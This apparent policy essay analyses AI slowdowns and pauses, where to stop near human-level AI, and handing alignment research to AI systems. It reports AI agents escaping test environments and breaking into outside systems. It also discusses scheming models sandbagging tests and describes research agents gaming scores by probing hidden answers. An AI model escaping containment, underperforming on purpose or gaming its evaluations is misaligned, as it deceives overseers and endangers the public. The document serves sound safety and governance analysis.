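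The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how difficult alignment is and governments could still end it sooner.

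*AI 2040* does not recommend Plan S, though its team is sympathetic to the idea. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, they expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. The version they like most would last at least three to five years, after which developers would scale up even more slowly than in Plan A.

### Slow progress or a full stop

Supporters of a gradual slowdown argue that alignment research may need more capable models, because researchers may learn as little about later systems from today's models as they learned about today's models from those of 2023. If capabilities increased in small steps, researchers could check whether their methods still work on a slightly stronger model and correct them before going further. Stronger models could also do more of the research. For these reasons, Lifland and colleagues would ideally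 let companies advance whenever they have a strong case that doing so is safe.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raises a different objection to pauses in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. He finds it more promising to choose the speed of development, going faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot keep up.

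People who prefer a full stop reply that developers can still end the pause and scale up gradually if researchers find that they cannot continue without stronger models. So few people have worked on alignment theory that nobody knows how far the field could get without such models.

Both pauses and slowdowns require someone to decide when it is safe to go on, either at the end of a pause or before every new model in a slowdown. A slowdown also requires governments to choose the right speed, which may be no easier than choosing the right moment to stop.

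A full stop is simpler to write into law and to check. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder for countries to coordinate, partly because safety assessors may need to see secret algorithms. But he warns that if countries cannot keep everyone stopped for long, they will soon have to work out how to proceed.

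Postponing slow scaling works only if the agreement lasts long enough to do it later. If governments are willing to hold back for only three years and spend all of that time studying today's models, they will have no time left to scale slowly. The case for using the early years to make careful progress is therefore stronger when people doubt that the agreement will last.

The case for gradual scaling also depends on whether failures are visible. In 2026, models broke rules in ways that people noticed and could study, so one opponent went too far in arguing online that the only extra evidence gradual scaling provides is that people are still alive. But if a model were scheming, a run of good results could persuade developers to take a step they cannot reverse.

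Some people want both a slowdown and a pause. Lifland helped write Plan A, which is a slowdown, but he also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations and show China that the United States is serious. Another suggestion is to turn the slowdown into a series of pauses. Developers would build stronger models only after there was broad agreement that researchers understood the ones they already had. This could take as long as slow, steady progress, but when nobody was sure whether the next model was safe, developers would wait instead of building it on schedule.

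## How much time companies can buy by slowing on their own

Companies can slow down without waiting for a law or a treaty, but the time they gain depends on the developers who carry on. If one company stops, the first dangerous system arrives when the next developer builds it. For any group of companies that agree to wait,

most time the group can buy = date the first developer outside the group would reach the dangerous level − date anyone would reach it in a race

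Suppose that if nobody slowed down, company A would reach the dangerous level in 12 months, company B in 15 and a Chinese developer, C, in 21. If A stops alone, it can gain at most three months, which is its lead over B. If B stops alone, it gains no time, because A would still get there first. If A and B stop together, they can gain up to nine months, which is A's lead over C. If they wait longer than that, C will get there first, and the extra waiting gains no more time.

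The formula treats the dates as fixed, but followers' dates often depend on the leader's progress. A Chinese company can train its models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), or steal algorithms and finished models. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because there would be less to copy. If C's date moved back to 24 months, A and B could wait for a year. But if C stole A's best model, most of the lead could disappear suddenly.

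### How long the leads are

The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040* assumes a responsible company would have a lead of one to twelve months. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the danger.

Figures from 2026 fit the roadmap's range, but a company acting alone can probably count only on the lower part of it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. One company could therefore gain a few months, and all the leading American companies together perhaps six to twelve. These are rough figures from an interested party, since Amodei uses them to show how much Anthropic loses from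 a short delay. Outsiders can't easily check them, because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and build on them, so a developer who stays out of a slowdown does not have to start from scratch.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also puts the American lead in research at a few months, but thinks that compute matters more. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match a year of its rival's research in a little over six months and spend the rest of the year on safety. An American company that had used up its lead over China by slowing down could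 also use this speed to rebuild it. The extra compute would not help against another American company with as many chips, and it would not delay the Chinese company in reaching the dangerous level.

### What companies did in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to help develop technical and governance tools for pacing, so that industry and governments could choose to buy time later. They did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

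In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
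3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei hoped pacing would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He ruled out halting training or technical progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's essay, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and the White House pushed back. By the end of November, however, Amodei could cite a White House accord on superintelligence that called for similar steps on evaluators. Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving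 at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and objected that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop.

OpenAI's slowdown that autumn began after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems over the summer. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed at least one leading company, OpenAI, by weeks to months. The cancelled model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release protects the public from a flawed product, but it delays more capable systems only if the company's researchers also stop using the model and what they learned from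 it.

In November, Pachocki put forward OpenAI's own proposal for pacing, which suggested common limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls along with pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross the limits until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The limits would bind companies jointly, so no single company would have to give up its lead. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, OpenAI also said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

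At the end of November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned the September plan into five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones. The government could also block a model that had reached certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

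Anthropic also took some steps before any law required them. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

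### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of such measures with a computer model of AI development where better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Its forecasters compare when a milestone arrives with and without a given measure, under many different assumptions, and report the median difference. Lifland used this method to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at two to three days.

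The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can still look for better algorithms, run experiments and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Losing two or three days out of 42 amounts to slowing research by roughly 5–7% during the delay.

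The same project has estimated the effect of other measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64% to about 20% and uses more of its chips to serve customers and do safety research.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
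| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | about 1 year |

The 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the feedback loop. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same computer model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain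 the extra year or two he hopes for.

These estimates depend on an unusually fast forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters all expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If Anthropic's progress depends more on its next pretrained model than the simulation assumes, the six-week delay will gain more time than estimated. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for the time gained to approach six weeks.

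The estimate of two or three days covers only the delay in capabilities, not the benefit of better security or of moving 100 people to safety work. If the extra security prevents a rival from stealing the next model, it could preserve months of Anthropic's lead. If Lifland is right, Anthropic has also given up only a few days of its research lead by slowing down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it may well be for customers waiting for the next model.

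### Whether voluntary steps lead to larger ones

Small steps could still matter if they make larger ones possible. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal version that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Companies would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each model to establish when its wait began. Rules like this need outside checks, because a company could otherwise claim to be waiting while it did the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes, as a first step, that companies report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports.

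Amodei also expects good practices to spread through competition for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. Mowshowitz finds this encouraging but doubts it justifies the strategy, because Anthropic's success also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

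The argument against slowing down alone is that a careful company may give up its lead and gain nothing. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an illustrative example in which the outcome has an 80% chance of being good if Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% if a rival does, so stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That reasoning applies to a pause long enough to lose the lead. A shorter pause could raise the 80% without letting a rival get ahead, so the argument is a weak objection to what Anthropic has done so far.

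The worry about self-interest is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. After the company announced its new measures, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*. One morning's trading proves little about motives, but the rise suggests that investors did not see the slowdown as a great sacrifice.

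Another commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out from the announcement alone, but evaluators inside the company might be able to if they can see its plans and compute use and are free to publish what they find. Audited compute reports and access for evaluators are therefore a better basis for a larger slowdown than the six-week delay, even though neither gains any time by itself.

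The companies' joint lead over China limits how much time larger voluntary measures can gain. The 15% cap on compute would gain about a year, but if the leading American companies are only 6–12 months ahead of China, it could use up their whole lead. Their advantage in compute and China's reliance on copying might extend the lead somewhat. Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and think governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

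## The case for pausing at roughly human-level AI

Companies that can gain only a few months to a year have to choose when to use that time. They could stop now and study today's models, or continue until their models can do most of the safety research. In the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the second option for a company with a short lead. The governments in *AI 2040* have a decade, and they also pause at about human level.

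The argument for such a pause has five premises:

1. Up to roughly human level, AI is dangerous, but safeguards can keep the danger tolerable.
2. Above that level, the danger rises steeply.
3. AI at that level speeds up safety research far more than weaker AI does.
4. Researchers learn more about dangerous systems by studying systems that are close to them.
5. The time available is limited, so developers should spend it where each month yields most.

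If all five are true, developers should keep going until their models reach roughly human level, then stop and use the time to make those models trustworthy.

### Why human level might be the best place to stop

People who accept the first premise usually rely on control, because they do not expect the models to be fully aligned. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo imagines AI systems from different companies monitoring one another's work, while others constantly try to get past the monitors so that people can fix the gaps. He thinks this can work for human-level tasks because a human expert can still look at what a system did and say what it should have done. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, adds physical barriers, describing data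 centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

These safeguards are part of a scenario in which governments have already agreed to slow down. A company with a six-month lead would struggle to build them in time, so the first premise is easier to defend for Plan A than for Plan C.

Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is part of the case for the second premise. Once a system is better than every expert, nobody can reliably say what it should have done. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also predicts that more capable systems will be more likely to scheme and harder to align. Even training them could be dangerous, because a system might become misaligned partway through and be too strong to contain. Human level is a natural place to stop only if the danger rises steeply there. If it rose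 at a constant rate, nothing would distinguish this level from those just below and above it.

The third premise follows from Amdahl's law. As long as people have to choose the experiments, they limit the pace of research. A system that can do every part of the work removes much of that limit, so it could speed up research far more than earlier improvements did. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because people would still have to check the results.

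The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds the fourth premise into a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research progresses at a moderate rate until developers have a system ready to deploy. Progress then becomes very rapid for weeks or months, because researchers can test the actual system, and stays fairly rapid for about another year. After that it returns to its earlier rate, and eventually slows to almost nothing. For many of the values he tries, the best policy is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready, and in some cases to hurry before then, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

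Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, so his results show what follows from the fourth premise but do not support it. He also considers only the interests of people alive today, and deliberately leaves open how capable the system in the harbour is. It might be well above human level, and the second premise implies that a pause there would be much more dangerous.

Time is limited for different reasons in different plans. A company has to move before its rivals overtake it. Governments could wait longer, but Alexander expects even a good agreement to collapse if they wait several decades. Carlsmith points out that even if AI systems did the research, it would still matter how much time they had.

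### How much each premise matters

The earlier model of alignment difficulty can show how the premises work together. Suppose again that alignment needs a median of five years of work, with a spread of 1, and that developers can pause at only one level of capability. Their chance of success is then

P(success) = (1 − risk) × Φ(ln(speed × length of pause / 5))

where "risk" is the chance of a catastrophe from building and using systems up to that level, and "speed" is how much faster safety research goes with their help. The speeds and risks in the table are invented for illustration.

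| Where developers pause | Speed | Risk | Success with a 1-year pause | Success with a 10-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 1.5× | 1% | 11% | 86% |
| Human level | 5× | 4% | 48% | 95% |
| Well above human level | 8× | 40% | 41% | 60% |

Pausing at human level is the best choice in both columns, but some premises matter more than others. The speed figure covers both the third and fourth premises, since more informative experiments also get the work done sooner. Either premise alone could justify the higher speed. If both were false, and human-level systems helped no more than today's, there would be no reason to wait for them before pausing.

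If only a year is available, the conclusion holds even if the first premise is badly wrong. Developers would do better to stop with today's models only if the risk of continuing to human level were above about 77%. If ten years are available, stopping with today's models is better once that risk is above about 14%, because researchers would probably finish the work with those models anyway.

The second premise is the reason for developers not to go further. With a one-year pause, they should continue well beyond human level if the risk of doing so is below about 30%. With a ten-year pause, the risk would have to be below about 5%.

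How much danger is worth accepting to reach human level therefore depends largely on how much time is available. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt about how dangerous each model is may still favour an early halt, as Scher and colleagues do, because they think governments can keep an agreement for decades.

The calculation also assumes that someone will build superintelligence after the pause, whether or not alignment has been solved. A 77% risk looks acceptable only under this assumption. If people could refuse to continue until alignment was solved, they would have no reason to take that risk.

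### Three thresholds near human level

People who propose to stop at "human level" may mean any of three thresholds. One is the handoff minimum, the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work if the system were also aligned. A system at this level can carry out AI research and continuing safety work, perhaps after extra training in its weak areas. It does not have to be aligned yet, because the purpose of the pause is to align it. Greenblatt and Larsen would stop at this level by default.

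The control maximum is the highest level of capability at which control still works. Above it, either the system can defeat its safeguards, or safeguards strong enough to contain it are so burdensome that the system is no longer worth using. The control maximum depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so better monitoring could raise it.

Top-expert-level AI is about as good as the best human experts in practically every profession, and is cheaper and faster. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, developers approach this level over several years and stop there in the mid-2030s.

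A pause works best if the handoff minimum is below the control maximum. Developers can then stop between the two, with a system that is capable enough to take over the work but still weak enough to contain. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this order but are not certain of it. If the order is reversed, a company will lose reliable control of its models before they are good enough for a handoff, and the first premise will be false at the point where the company planned to pause.

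AI that matches top human experts in every field is probably capable enough to take over the management of AI safety, since a system could do that job without being an excellent surgeon or tax lawyer. Redwood Research suggests that the first systems to take over this work should match top human experts in safety research and in judgement about the wider situation, but says that nobody knows what would be enough.

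A pause at roughly human-level AI would hand work over to systems only slightly more capable than the handoff requires. These systems could already work much faster than people, so making them more capable would gain little speed where human checking is the bottleneck. After the handoff, they could spend the equivalent of years of human thought deciding whether to build a more capable successor.

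### Why human level is not a single point

All three thresholds are harder to locate than to define, because AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They were less impressive at choosing what to try next, as Anthropic found when it compared its models' suggestions with strong choices by its researchers. Both tasks are part of research, but a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research decision was good.

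In training, developers can reward a model for a correct proof or a faster program, but they have much less basis for rewarding good strategy or sound philosophical argument. Greenblatt and Larsen think this makes current models better at coding and AI research than at safety work. They also find models quite good at producing philosophy that seems valid but isn't.

A system is ready for a handoff only when it is good enough at every skill the handoff requires, but a single strong skill can make it dangerous before then. If judgement improves slowly, a model may be far beyond human level at hacking and AI research by the time its judgement is good enough for a handoff. Larsen's 80% range is that AI with the minimum capabilities for a handoff would speed up AI research by 5 to 100 times. At the low end, the pause would begin with systems not much better than the best people, while at the high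 end the world might already have changed dramatically.

Redwood Research describes a particularly awkward version of this problem. A handoff might require AI systems that can learn as much from very little information as a top expert can, because some of the most important decisions come with hardly any data. But AI systems can also train on far more data than anyone could take in during a lifetime, so a system that learned this efficiently could soon become much better than any expert. Redwood Research tentatively concludes that a handoff would not require such efficient learning. If it does, there may be no stable human level to pause at, unless learning this way is so expensive that developers can use it only occasionally.

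Developers could reduce the gap by training judgement directly. For example, they could test whether a model can rediscover research it has never seen, and reward it for reasoning well. The model would then reach the handoff minimum before becoming as dangerous in other ways. But better reasoning may also make a model better at scheming and speed up AI development in general.

### When to stop earlier or go further

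Greenblatt and Larsen treat the handoff minimum as a default and describe several reasons to depart from it. One is that control may fail before that point, in which case the natural place to stop is the last model the company can confidently contain. Even so, they think a company with a short lead would probably reduce total risk by accepting some danger of losing control, because it would have more time to prepare the handoff. The one-year column of the table shows the same trade-off.

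A company with a large lead has reason to stop sooner, because it can pause before it reaches the threshold and still have enough time to pause again when it gets there. Individual companies are unlikely to have such a lead, but an international agreement could create one. This is why developers in Plan A can approach top-expert-level AI over several years.

Poor security can also favour an earlier slowdown. If American companies slow down together, Chinese companies that rely on stolen models and algorithms will slow down too, so the Americans will lose little of their lead. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the American companies could then develop AI only as fast as China would on its own. They might never stop, but they would have more time to prepare at each level of AI capability. This advice depends on how much of China's progress comes from theft.

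Developers might also have reasons to go beyond the handoff minimum before handing off. Stronger models will help if the models' ability limits safety research and people can still control them. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this and expect human understanding to be the limit, because people have to follow the research closely enough to know that it is right. More capable models would then spend more of their time waiting for human review.

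If developers could reliably prevent scheming in more capable AIs but had not finished the rest of the preparation for a handoff, it would also be safer to continue. Greenblatt and Larsen do not expect this situation either, because they think scheming will probably be the main obstacle to a handoff.

Some developers may not want a handoff, and might instead want AI that can help the United States slow its rivals or find ways to increase human intelligence so that people can manage superintelligence themselves. Their limit would be the control maximum. In Plan D, a safety team has no say in when to stop, and may have to wait for stronger models before it can complete even basic research on a safe handoff.

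A company that wants to keep going could easily persuade itself that one of these exceptions applies, since a stronger model will nearly always be useful for something. Redwood Research worries about this bias, and about companies delaying the handoff because it sounds more frightening than building a better model. Such a company could pass every threshold and then gradually lose effective control as events became too fast for its staff to follow. The post therefore recommends a strong presumption for handing off near the minimum.

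### How developers would know they had arrived

A rule to stop at the handoff minimum is useful only if developers can tell when they have reached it. Existing measurements are already becoming less informative. METR has tracked progress by the length of coding tasks that models can complete on their own, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR's benchmark has saturated, meaning that leading models score too high on it to show clearly how fast they are improving. Even a harder coding test would not measure the judgement that a handoff requires.

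Greenblatt and Larsen suggest tests in which people can check an answer that is hard for the model to check. Researchers could give a model only what people knew in 2005, ask it to propose strategies for the following years, and compare those strategies with what happened. They could also ask it to design a rocket without testing any of the parts, and engineers could then build the rocket and see whether it flew. But a handoff involves new problems that nobody can check in this way, and no test can fully establish that good results will carry over to them.

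A scheming model could also do badly on tests on purpose, so that developers underestimate it and keep training. Even an honest model may score too low, because the handoff minimum depends on both how a system performs when first tested and what it could do after further training.

Measuring whether the model is safe is harder still. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system with a given risk of catastrophe fails each test with that same probability. One pass is enough to separate extreme cases, since a system with a 20% risk is 16 times as likely to pass as one with a 95% risk. Risks of 10% and 20% are much harder to tell apart, because those systems pass 90% and 80% of the time. If both risks seemed equally likely at first, the system would have to pass about 20 tests in a row before the lower one became ten times as likely as the higher one. Real tests may be better than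 this, but developers could easily end up knowing that a system is not obviously terrible without knowing whether it is safe enough.

Stopping too early and stopping too late carry different risks. A company that stops too early uses up its lead working with less capable AI assistants. If it then has to resume because a rival is catching up, it may reach the handoff minimum with no time left to prepare. Bostrom adds that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse to support a later one. A company that stops too late may have a model it cannot contain, and a later pause won't help if that model has already escaped or corrupted the research.

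In the table, a company with one year loses 37 percentage points by pausing with today's models instead of at human level, but only 7 by going well above it. With ten years, the losses are 9 and 35 points. Stopping too early can therefore be the worse mistake when time is short, while governments with plenty of time should worry much more about going too far. These figures make an early pause look worse than it need be, because they exclude the possibility that developers notice the mistake with enough time left to move on to the right level.

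Fast progress makes the threshold easier to miss. If AI research is running at six times its ordinary speed, developers who notice the threshold two months late will have overshot it by a year of ordinary progress. Because they can test a model only once it exists, they may also pass the threshold in the jump from one model to the next. Smaller jumps would help. Plan A allows several years to approach the threshold, which would give developers many models to compare, while a company with a six-month lead might have to decide whether to pause based on only one or two.

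## How much alignment research AI systems could do during a pause

The comparison in the previous section assumed, for illustration, that human-level AI would make safety research five times as fast. The value of pausing at human level depends heavily on the actual speedup. If research went 20 times as fast, one year might be enough to solve a problem that would take people 20 years.

### From closely watched assistants to trusted researchers

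Plans to automate alignment research usually follow the same sequence. At first, researchers do not fully trust the AI systems, so they keep the systems under control and assign work that humans can check, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for flaws in other models. The researchers use the results to make the systems more trustworthy. Eventually the systems take over the research and look for methods that would still work on superintelligence.

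*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a plan as a chain of models. Each model helps people study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which then helps assess the next model. The hope is that small steps will let each model do the research needed to align the one after it. No earlier model can help assess the first one, so people have to establish in some other way that it isn't scheming. If they are wrong, the first model could sabotage the research on every model that follows.

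Handoff happens when people stop directing this process. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, calls this "deferring" to AI systems, which would do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a rival's misaligned AI, and make the strategic decisions. People could still correct the systems and would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

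Greenblatt's condition for the first systems to take over is that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects, which does not require perfect alignment. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because systems that start inside it should keep improving, as a ball in a bowl rolls towards the bottom. Small differences at the start can compound over generations. If each generation has 20% fewer serious faults than the last, about a third remain after five generations, but if each has 20% more, there are about two and a half times as many as at the start.

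Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. With a good start, he gives the AI systems perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only about a month's lead over rivals. But getting a good start is most of the problem. He thinks a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

Developers could also hand over the work gradually. They might trust AI systems to choose experiments while people keep making the strategic decisions, and hand over those decisions only when later systems have proved trustworthy enough to make them.

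### Converting calendar time into research time

Greenblatt suggests that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. A three-year pause would still not contain 90 years of research, because some of the work would take as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. If AI cannot speed up a share s of the work and does the rest k times faster, then

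speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If s is 0.2, the fixed part of a year of ordinary research still takes 0.2 years, and the remaining 0.8 takes 0.8/30, or about 0.027 years. The year's work then takes 0.227 years, so research goes about 4.4 times as fast. The table shows how many years of ordinary research would fit into a three-year pause.

| Share AI cannot speed up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 30 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster |
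|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 years | 37 years | 50 years |
| 20% | 11 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 80% | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |

Once AI is ten times as fast as people, making it faster adds little unless the share of the work that AI can't speed up is very small. When that share is 50%, going from 30 times human speed to 100 times adds less than two months of research over the whole pause, while reducing the share to 20% adds more than seven years. If the share is s, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/s, however fast the AI becomes.

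In the earlier model, where alignment needs a median of five years of work, a three-year pause without help from AI has a 30% chance of being long enough. If AI is 30 times as fast as people, the chance rises to 56% when the fixed share is 50%, and to 83% when it is 20%. The fivefold overall speedup in the previous section would require a fixed share of about 17%.

The formula also implies that safeguards that slow AI down would reduce research output by a smaller proportion. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reed (2026) that a temporary pause might allow developers to use methods that make AI two to ten times slower. Suppose safeguards reduce the AI's speed from 30 times human speed to six. A three-year pause would then yield nine years of research instead of 13 if the fixed share is 20%, and 5.1 instead of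 5.8 if it is 50%. The loss is larger if the safeguards also make people do more checking, because that increases the fixed share.

These figures assume the AI systems are fully useful from the first day. If researchers spend the first of the three years making them trustworthy and work only twice as fast that year, the pause yields about 11 years of research rather than 13. A one-year pause would end before the faster stage began.

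Some of the research may have to happen in sequence. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of such work. If AI worked 30 times as fast as people, ten years of work would fit into a three-year pause only if the share that AI can't speed up were below about 28%. For thirty years of work, that share would have to be below about 7%.

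Serial research can still benefit from AI, because a researcher who thinks faster may reach the next idea sooner. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he hopes for AI researchers that might number a billion and think at 100 times human speed. For serial work, their speed matters much more than their number, but that speed helps only with steps that consist of thinking.

### What AI cannot easily speed up

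Nobody has measured the fixed share for alignment research. It depends partly on how quickly people can understand a month's worth of work that an AI system did in a day. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that AI systems could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to study. Another AI system would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, to test whether it kept what matters.

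After a handoff, people would no longer have to follow everything, so this part of the delay would shrink. Developers therefore have some choice over how large the fixed share is. If they accept an AI system's results without checking them, they can move very quickly, but they are also more likely to build on a mistake.

Experiments are another source of delay. If a training run takes three months, an AI researcher has to wait three months for the result, however fast it thinks. Extra chips may shorten the wait but cannot remove it. In five days, an AI researcher can run 240 half-hour tests one after another, but only one test that requires watching an agent work for all five days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that the harder failures may appear only in such long tasks, in which case alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. It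 suggests training models to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can run the most promising ones first.

Some questions also have answers that are hard to check. The institute's researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Alignment research has many of these because it relies on proxies, and researchers have to decide how far results from tests on a weaker model, or in an artificial setting, apply to a powerful one.

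### AI systems as alignment researchers in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem resembles people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

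On a task that involved choosing the better of two chat responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another promising one failed on code.

The result did not carry over to a commercial model. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models used to develop those ideas.

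The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. They also worked out the hidden answers to some questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

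In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described the experiment on ten known alignment failures in more detail. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model, and tested them. They had to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks at once without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

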